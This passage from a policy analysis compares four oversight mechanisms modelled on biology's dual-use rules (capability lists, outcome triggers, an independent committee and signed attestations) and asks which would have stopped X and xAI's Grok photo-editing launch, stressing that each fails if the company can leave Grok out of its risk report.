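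Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. The criticism is fair in X's case, but the DSA requires only the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, while the ban also covers small websites and separate apps. A company also cannot escape the ban by leaving a product out of a report.

### Which mechanism would have caught it

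Four mechanisms from biology's dual-use oversight might have stopped or changed the launch. The last column of the table is for the case in which X and xAI could decide for themselves what each mechanism covered.

| Mechanism | Would it have caught the launch? | If the companies chose the scope |
|---|---|---|
| List of capabilities | Yes, if it covered every launch that edits photographs of real people | Fails if the list does not apply to Grok |
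| Outcome trigger | Yes, if X's safety staff applied it | Fails if a team that wants to launch applies it |
| Independent committee | Yes, if it could call in the launch and hold it | Fails if it sees only what the companies send |
| Signed attestation | Not alone, but it would show who decided | Fails unnoticed, because the signature can be truthful |

The list would have been the most reliable trigger if it worked like the 2014 American policy, which sent every project with a listed pathogen to the committee. A list that covers only new capabilities could have missed Grok, because the chatbot could already edit photographs months before December. The launch changed how many people could use the tool and how far the pictures travelled, as in the invented example of an image editor that becomes free and gets a sharing button.

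The DSA's "critical impact" test is an outcome trigger, and it was already in force. Its result depends heavily on who applies it. X's safety staff seem to have expected serious harm, while the company's own report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A rule that lets management choose between such assessments will rarely stop a launch that management wants.

The committee addresses what seems to have been the real failure at X, where people saw the danger but could not act on it. It would have needed the right to choose which launches to review. Reviewers under the P3CO framework could review only the proposals that agencies sent them, and a committee at X with the same limit might never have seen a tool that xAI built.

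A signature would have given investigators a name, a date and a stated reason to help with the questions that are still open, though it would not have uncovered anything by itself. It might also have had some effect before the launch, because an executive who had received the safety staff's warnings would probably have hesitated to sign a statement that it carried no serious risk.

All four fail if the company can leave Grok out. The attestation would be the most misleading, because an executive could truthfully sign that X had assessed every service within the scope of its review, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the scope excluded Grok. A committee member might at least ask about the omission.

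The American policy of 2026 suggests a remedy. Under it, a university that takes federal life-science money cannot exempt a laboratory by calling it somebody else's project. An equivalent rule for a platform would cover every function available to users, whichever company in the group built it. An auditor could test compliance by listing what the app can do and checking whether each item appears in the risk report. Doing this for X before the launch would have shown that the report omitted Grok.
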